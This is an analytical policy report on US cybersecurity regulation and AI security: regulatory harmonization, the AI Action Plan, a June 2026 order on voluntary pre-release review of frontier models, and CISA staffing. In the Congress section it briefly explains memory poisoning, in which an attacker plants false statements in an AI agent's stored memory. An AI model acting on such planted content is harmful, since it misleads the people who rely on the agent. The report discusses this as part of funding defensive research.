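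GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies, 80 of which require companies to send reports to the government. In finance, 15 regulations from eight agencies require companies to report incidents, although a company may be subject to only some of them. GAO called the requirements "potentially duplicative" because they call for the same types of report. Cybersecurity is only a minor part of many of the regulations. The Congressional Research Service cautions in *Cybersecurity* that nobody knows how many facilities face overlapping requirements, and that aligning the requirements might sacrifice the benefits of reports designed for one sector.

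In 2024, Wong and Amy Chang had already analyzed the responses to an earlier ONCD request for advice. According to R Street Institute's *Decoding Organizations' Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (2024), most respondents preferred sector-specific rules developed with industry to a single set for everyone. In Inside Cybersecurity's *R Street sees opportunity through new request for information* (2025), Wong added that nobody clearly understood what the government meant by harmonization. She wanted officials to ask industry narrower questions before cutting any rules, and to make sure they heard from small businesses.

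Wong suggested a basic standard for every sector, with stricter rules for sensitive ones. Regulators could agree, for example, that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is important everywhere. Companies would have some freedom in how they did it. Regulators could also agree that companies must fix known software flaws, and "disagree later on" about the deadline.

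This is a realistic way to start, but it would leave much of the burden in place because companies' difficulties come largely from the details that Wong would postpone. GAO lists differences in what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it and what the report must contain. If regulators agree that reporting matters but keep different deadlines, a company still has to track every deadline.

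Wong and Pugh also wrote that no central body had the authority to require independent regulators to take part. According to GAO, ONCD has a legal duty to coordinate efforts to streamline cyber rules. That duty does not let the office compel an independent commission to change its rules, and years of federal efforts had made only limited progress by July 2026.

In May 2025, Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford introduced the *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025*, which would meet part of the request. The bill would put the regulators on a committee chaired by the National Cyber Director and give them a year to write a common framework. Three to five agencies would then test the framework in a pilot that is voluntary for both agencies and companies. Regulators would have to consult the committee before changing their cybersecurity rules, but they would not have to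 follow its advice. The only new power agencies would gain is to waive rules during the pilot.

The bill would therefore bring regulators together but not require them to agree. For ONCD to "establish" baseline rules, as Wong and Pugh proposed, Congress would probably have to pass a stronger law. That law would give a White House office power over commissions that Congress deliberately made independent, a drawback Wong and Pugh do not address. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025* still showed the weaker bill's referral to committee as its last action.

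The next test of alignment is a 2022 law that requires many infrastructure companies to report incidents to CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the law's final rules to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance makes fixing these inefficiencies less important than ever. Software can turn one set of facts into several reports, which would make duplicate reporting cheaper. It helps less when two rules conflict, because the company still has to decide how to satisfy both.

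### Congress: research money and training

In January Wong and Pugh asked Congress to fund partnerships between federal agencies, companies and universities. Researchers would study AI's effects in practice, including what happens when organizations combine language models with older security tools. In May Wong and Saade asked for money to study the security of AI agents through grants, research hubs and partnerships with industry.

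In her May filing for the R Street Institute, Wong proposed including similar work in the national research plan. She called for shared testbeds where researchers could watch agents under simulated conditions. She also proposed permanent identifiers and activity logs, which investigators could use after an incident to trace an action to a particular agent and reconstruct what led to it.

Wong and Saade accept that companies already have strong reasons to secure their own products. They argue for public money because some risks affect several companies' products and no one is clearly responsible for them. One example is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false statement in the information an agent stores from earlier tasks to guide later ones. The agent may then treat the statement as fact and act on it much later.

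If one company trained the model, another built the agent, a third supplied the memory database and a fourth deployed the agent, each could reasonably blame a failure on another. A company that investigated would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could use whatever it published. Government-funded research with public results would help all of them.

This is a good argument for research, but it does not settle who must fix the problem. Wong and Saade observe that these risks lack both clear ownership and clear liability, and a research grant would add knowledge without assigning either. Under their guidelines, each organization would assign responsibility for failures, but binding its suppliers would take contracts or a change in liability law.

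In the January R Street Institute paper, Wong and Pugh also wanted Congress to support legislation on workers' skills and create incentives for businesses to prepare non-technical staff for an economy that uses AI. They did not say whether the incentives should be grants, tax credits or something else. They asked Congress to support replacing outdated government computer systems and expanding secure data centers in the United States. The paper gives each of these two proposals only one sentence, though either could cost far more than the research.

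None of the four texts gives a budget or staffing figure, which matters most for ongoing work. Federal policy recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and if CISA wrote an AI framework for each, it would have to revise all of them as the technology changed.

Wong has been more specific on a smaller subject. In *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch*, Schuman, Wong and Vitka (2026) requested funding and explicit legal authority for House officials to offer members and staff voluntary help in securing their personal devices and accounts. They mention AI only in passing, as something that makes cyber threats more potent. In a similar statement to the Senate, *Haiman Wong Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support*, they suggested $500,000 in funding. Appropriators expect that kind of detail more than readers of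 a priorities paper do, and they would need it before they could pay for the AI proposals.

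## What the government did, and what critics dispute

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Wong reviewed it favorably the next day in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. She wrote that the administration had made cybersecurity "a foundational priority" and not "a mere compliance exercise".

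Wong first highlighted the AI Action Plan's treatment of open models. Officials recognized that these models could become global standards and left developers free to decide how open to be. They also promised help, such as better access to computing power for startups and universities. On infrastructure, Wong liked that the plan combined faster permits for data centers with a ban on foreign adversaries' technology in the systems that support AI.

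She also approved of the plan to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for their potential to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Her approval fits poorly with the suspicion of "AI safety" in her March filing with Pugh, since checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a standard safety test. Wong evidently accepted the test when officials presented it as a national security measure.

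Wong's one warning was that the plan "only marks the beginning" and that the hard part would be carrying out its actions, sustaining them and adapting them as threats changed. *R Street emphasizes implementation details as key to addressing cyber taskings*, a press report that the R Street Institute reproduced, put that warning in its headline.

### How the requests fared

The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), can be set against what Wong and her co-authors had requested that spring.

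| Request | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open-source AI (Wong and Pugh) | Better access to computing power and research resources; a drive to get smaller businesses using open models | Adopted |
| AI security frameworks for particular industries (Wong and Pugh) | NIST-led standards work in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture; Homeland Security guidance on AI vulnerabilities | Partly adopted |
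| Wider sharing of AI incidents and threats (Wong and Saade) | An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by Homeland Security | Adopted |
| Protection for security researchers (Wong and Pugh) | A hackathon to test AI systems, but no rules on what researchers may do | Absent |
| A national privacy law (Wong and Pugh) | Privacy safeguards for some federal data, but no national standard | Absent |
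| Liability protection for lower-risk open models (Wong and Pugh) | A review of Federal Trade Commission cases for theories of liability that burden AI | Absent |

Some of these matches are only partial. Officials backed open models but left out the voluntary security checklist that Wong and Pugh wanted to accompany them. NIST, not CISA, is responsible for the industry work, and its stated purposes are to speed up the adoption of standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity. A utility seeking advice on securing an AI system at a substation would get more from the Homeland Security guidance, which is not specific to any industry.

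The plan matched Wong's recommendations more closely on measurement. In May she had asked for shared testbeds and for NIST's consortium to continue its work, and the White House included both in the plan. It also told NIST to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI systems for their own purposes.

None of this shows that Wong or Pugh changed anyone's mind. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), and many of the plan's ideas also appear in a bipartisan House report from December 2024. New America (2025), a think tank that opposed the revocation and defended much of Biden's order, filed comments on the same day as Wong and Pugh and also asked for support for open models and a leading role for NIST in evaluation.

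The White House could not have enacted firm versions of the three missing items alone, but it could have endorsed them, as Wong and Pugh had asked it to do for privacy. Instead, it proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, which leaves the patchwork of state privacy laws unchanged.

Good-faith research on AI security still lacked clear legal protection afterwards. In an unsigned filing in October 2025, the R Street Institute asked Congress and the Justice Department to clarify that protection. The following June, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and made no exception for researchers. People who find a flaw without the system owner's permission are no safer than before, though those who test with permission should have little to fear.

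### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Wong restated her position in March 2026, when the administration released a National Cybersecurity Strategy. She wrote in the R Street Institute's *Statement responding to the Trump administration's new National Cybersecurity Strategy* that "expanding compliance requirements alone does not necessarily improve security outcomes". She still preferred aligning existing rules and working more closely with companies.

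Wong leaves out some arguments for this position. Methods for testing AI are still immature, so a law that required particular tests could commit companies to bad ones. A voluntary scheme can start within weeks and change just as fast. Compulsory review would also give officials more power than a voluntary scheme does, and they could abuse it. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute saw this danger even in a voluntary scheme. He feared that the government could "weaponize" its discretion over which models to examine against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

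New America argued in its reply that people will not trust AI enough to adopt it widely unless it has been tested, as bridges and medicines are. It wanted the plan to emphasize rigorous evaluation of public and private systems, before and after deployment. It also argued that Biden had built on work from Trump's first term, including a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, so scrapping Biden's work would waste some of Trump's own.

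The firmest rules New America defended applied to federal agencies, which had to publish inventories of their AI uses and follow minimum safeguards where people's rights were at stake. It did not propose a law requiring private developers to submit to testing. New America and Wong therefore disagree less than their opposite verdicts on the Biden order suggest.

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, challenged voluntary guidance more directly. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers call the Action Plan an "ambitious foundation" and reject burdensome regulation. But they expect voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government to fall short as the companies come to have more to lose by being open.

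A company loses little by letting officials test a model that cannot do much harm. But if the tests show that the model can break into banks, telling the government might delay a very profitable release. The company would then have the most reason to withhold the results that officials most need.

Egan and colleagues also answer the argument about innovation by warning that a disaster or a "regulatory vacuum" could itself derail progress. They compare the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back for decades. They want the White House to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. In the meantime, they want Congress to give AI whistleblowers more protection.

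Someone who shares Wong's outlook could accept this modest proposal, because companies would face no new testing duty as long as they cooperated. Wong and Pugh's March filing has no fallback for companies that don't cooperate, so the government would have to improvise after the first serious refusal.

### What the June 2026 order can show

Events in 2026 partly tested the argument. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The White House considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines, CSIS reported, but technology companies and other officials objected. Trump was due to sign a milder order on May 21 but called it off, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2. The final text gave the government up to 30 days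 with a new model, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access and work with it to select the trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, that get the model next. Officials may not use these provisions to require licensing or approval.

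Critics of the revocation can claim some vindication, because the administration that had cancelled Biden's reporting requirements now wanted to examine powerful models before their release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said that Trump's team had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

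Wong's approach gets some support too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had testing agreements with CAISI, all praised the order.

But praise on the day of signing doesn't show whether a company would still cooperate when doing so went against its interests. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined "covered" too narrowly or the review was too short. The scheme also deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify. And because the tests are classified, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reviews have caught anything.

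The order is also a poor test of voluntary guidance, because the government was still using compulsion elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. If other developers now volunteer their models, they may do so partly to avoid the same treatment. High participation would then be weak evidence that guidance works on its own.

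Several people who welcomed the order wanted Congress to go further. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, promoted a bill that would require the Energy Department to run compulsory evaluations of advanced AI. The leaders of two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called for mandatory rules. The White House has continued to rely on persuasion. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that in November 2026 the White House's AI task force discussed ways to "encourage" banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

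### Can the agencies do the work?

Voluntary guidance depends on capable agencies even more than regulation does, because a company may obey a badly written rule for fear of a fine but will ignore bad advice. Wong came close to this point in her March 2026 statement when she called skilled personnel and operational expertise "indispensable" to securing complex systems. She was praising the strategy's workforce section, though, and did not discuss staffing at any particular agency.

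By early June 2025, CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, as Geller (2025) reported in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*. Seven weeks later, the White House gave CISA and its parent department new AI tasks in the Action Plan.

CISA has started to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people (Greig 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). By September 2026 about 250 candidates were waiting for clearance, and Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October the agency began a yearlong review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

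A smaller CISA might still serve infrastructure operators well if its people are in the right places, and the June order gave it useful work, such as helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But 300 recruits would replace fewer than a third of the people who left, and new staff take time to learn what their predecessors knew. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO in August to investigate, complaining that little was known about how CISA had made up for the lost expertise.

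CISA has also lost standing. The White House left it out of the AI task force it launched in autumn 2026. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. Wong and Pugh had wanted CISA to lead much of that work.

Progress on the AI information sharing center is harder to trace. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House announced what sounds like a different body, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that AI had found. This looks like the clearinghouse that Trump's June order told the Treasury to form. AI companies take part in it, which is one feature Egan and colleagues wanted for the planned center.

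The clearinghouse, however, deals with flaws in all kinds of software and coordinates the patches. The center was supposed to spread warnings about threats to AI systems themselves, which is closer to what Wong and Saade had proposed for AI agents. The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 fiscal year.

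Both bodies also depend on companies' willingness to share information, and companies want legal protection for doing so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress has let it lapse twice, including briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap bill keeps it in force until December 11, 2026.

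Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law's protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Voluntary cooperation still depends on Congress passing a law, because a company's lawyers can hardly recommend a long-term commitment to share information when the protection may disappear within weeks.

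CAISI can do the testing but may not be free to publish the results. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and told it to run unclassified evaluations. A year later, a week after Trump signed his order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining the center in. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

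There is a good case for some secrecy, since detailed results can help attackers, and Budd acknowledged the NSA's expertise in such matters. But he said CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings help other researchers. Officials could address much of the security concern by withholding working attacks while still publishing scores and general methods, since a hospital choosing between two AI systems can't use a classified benchmark.
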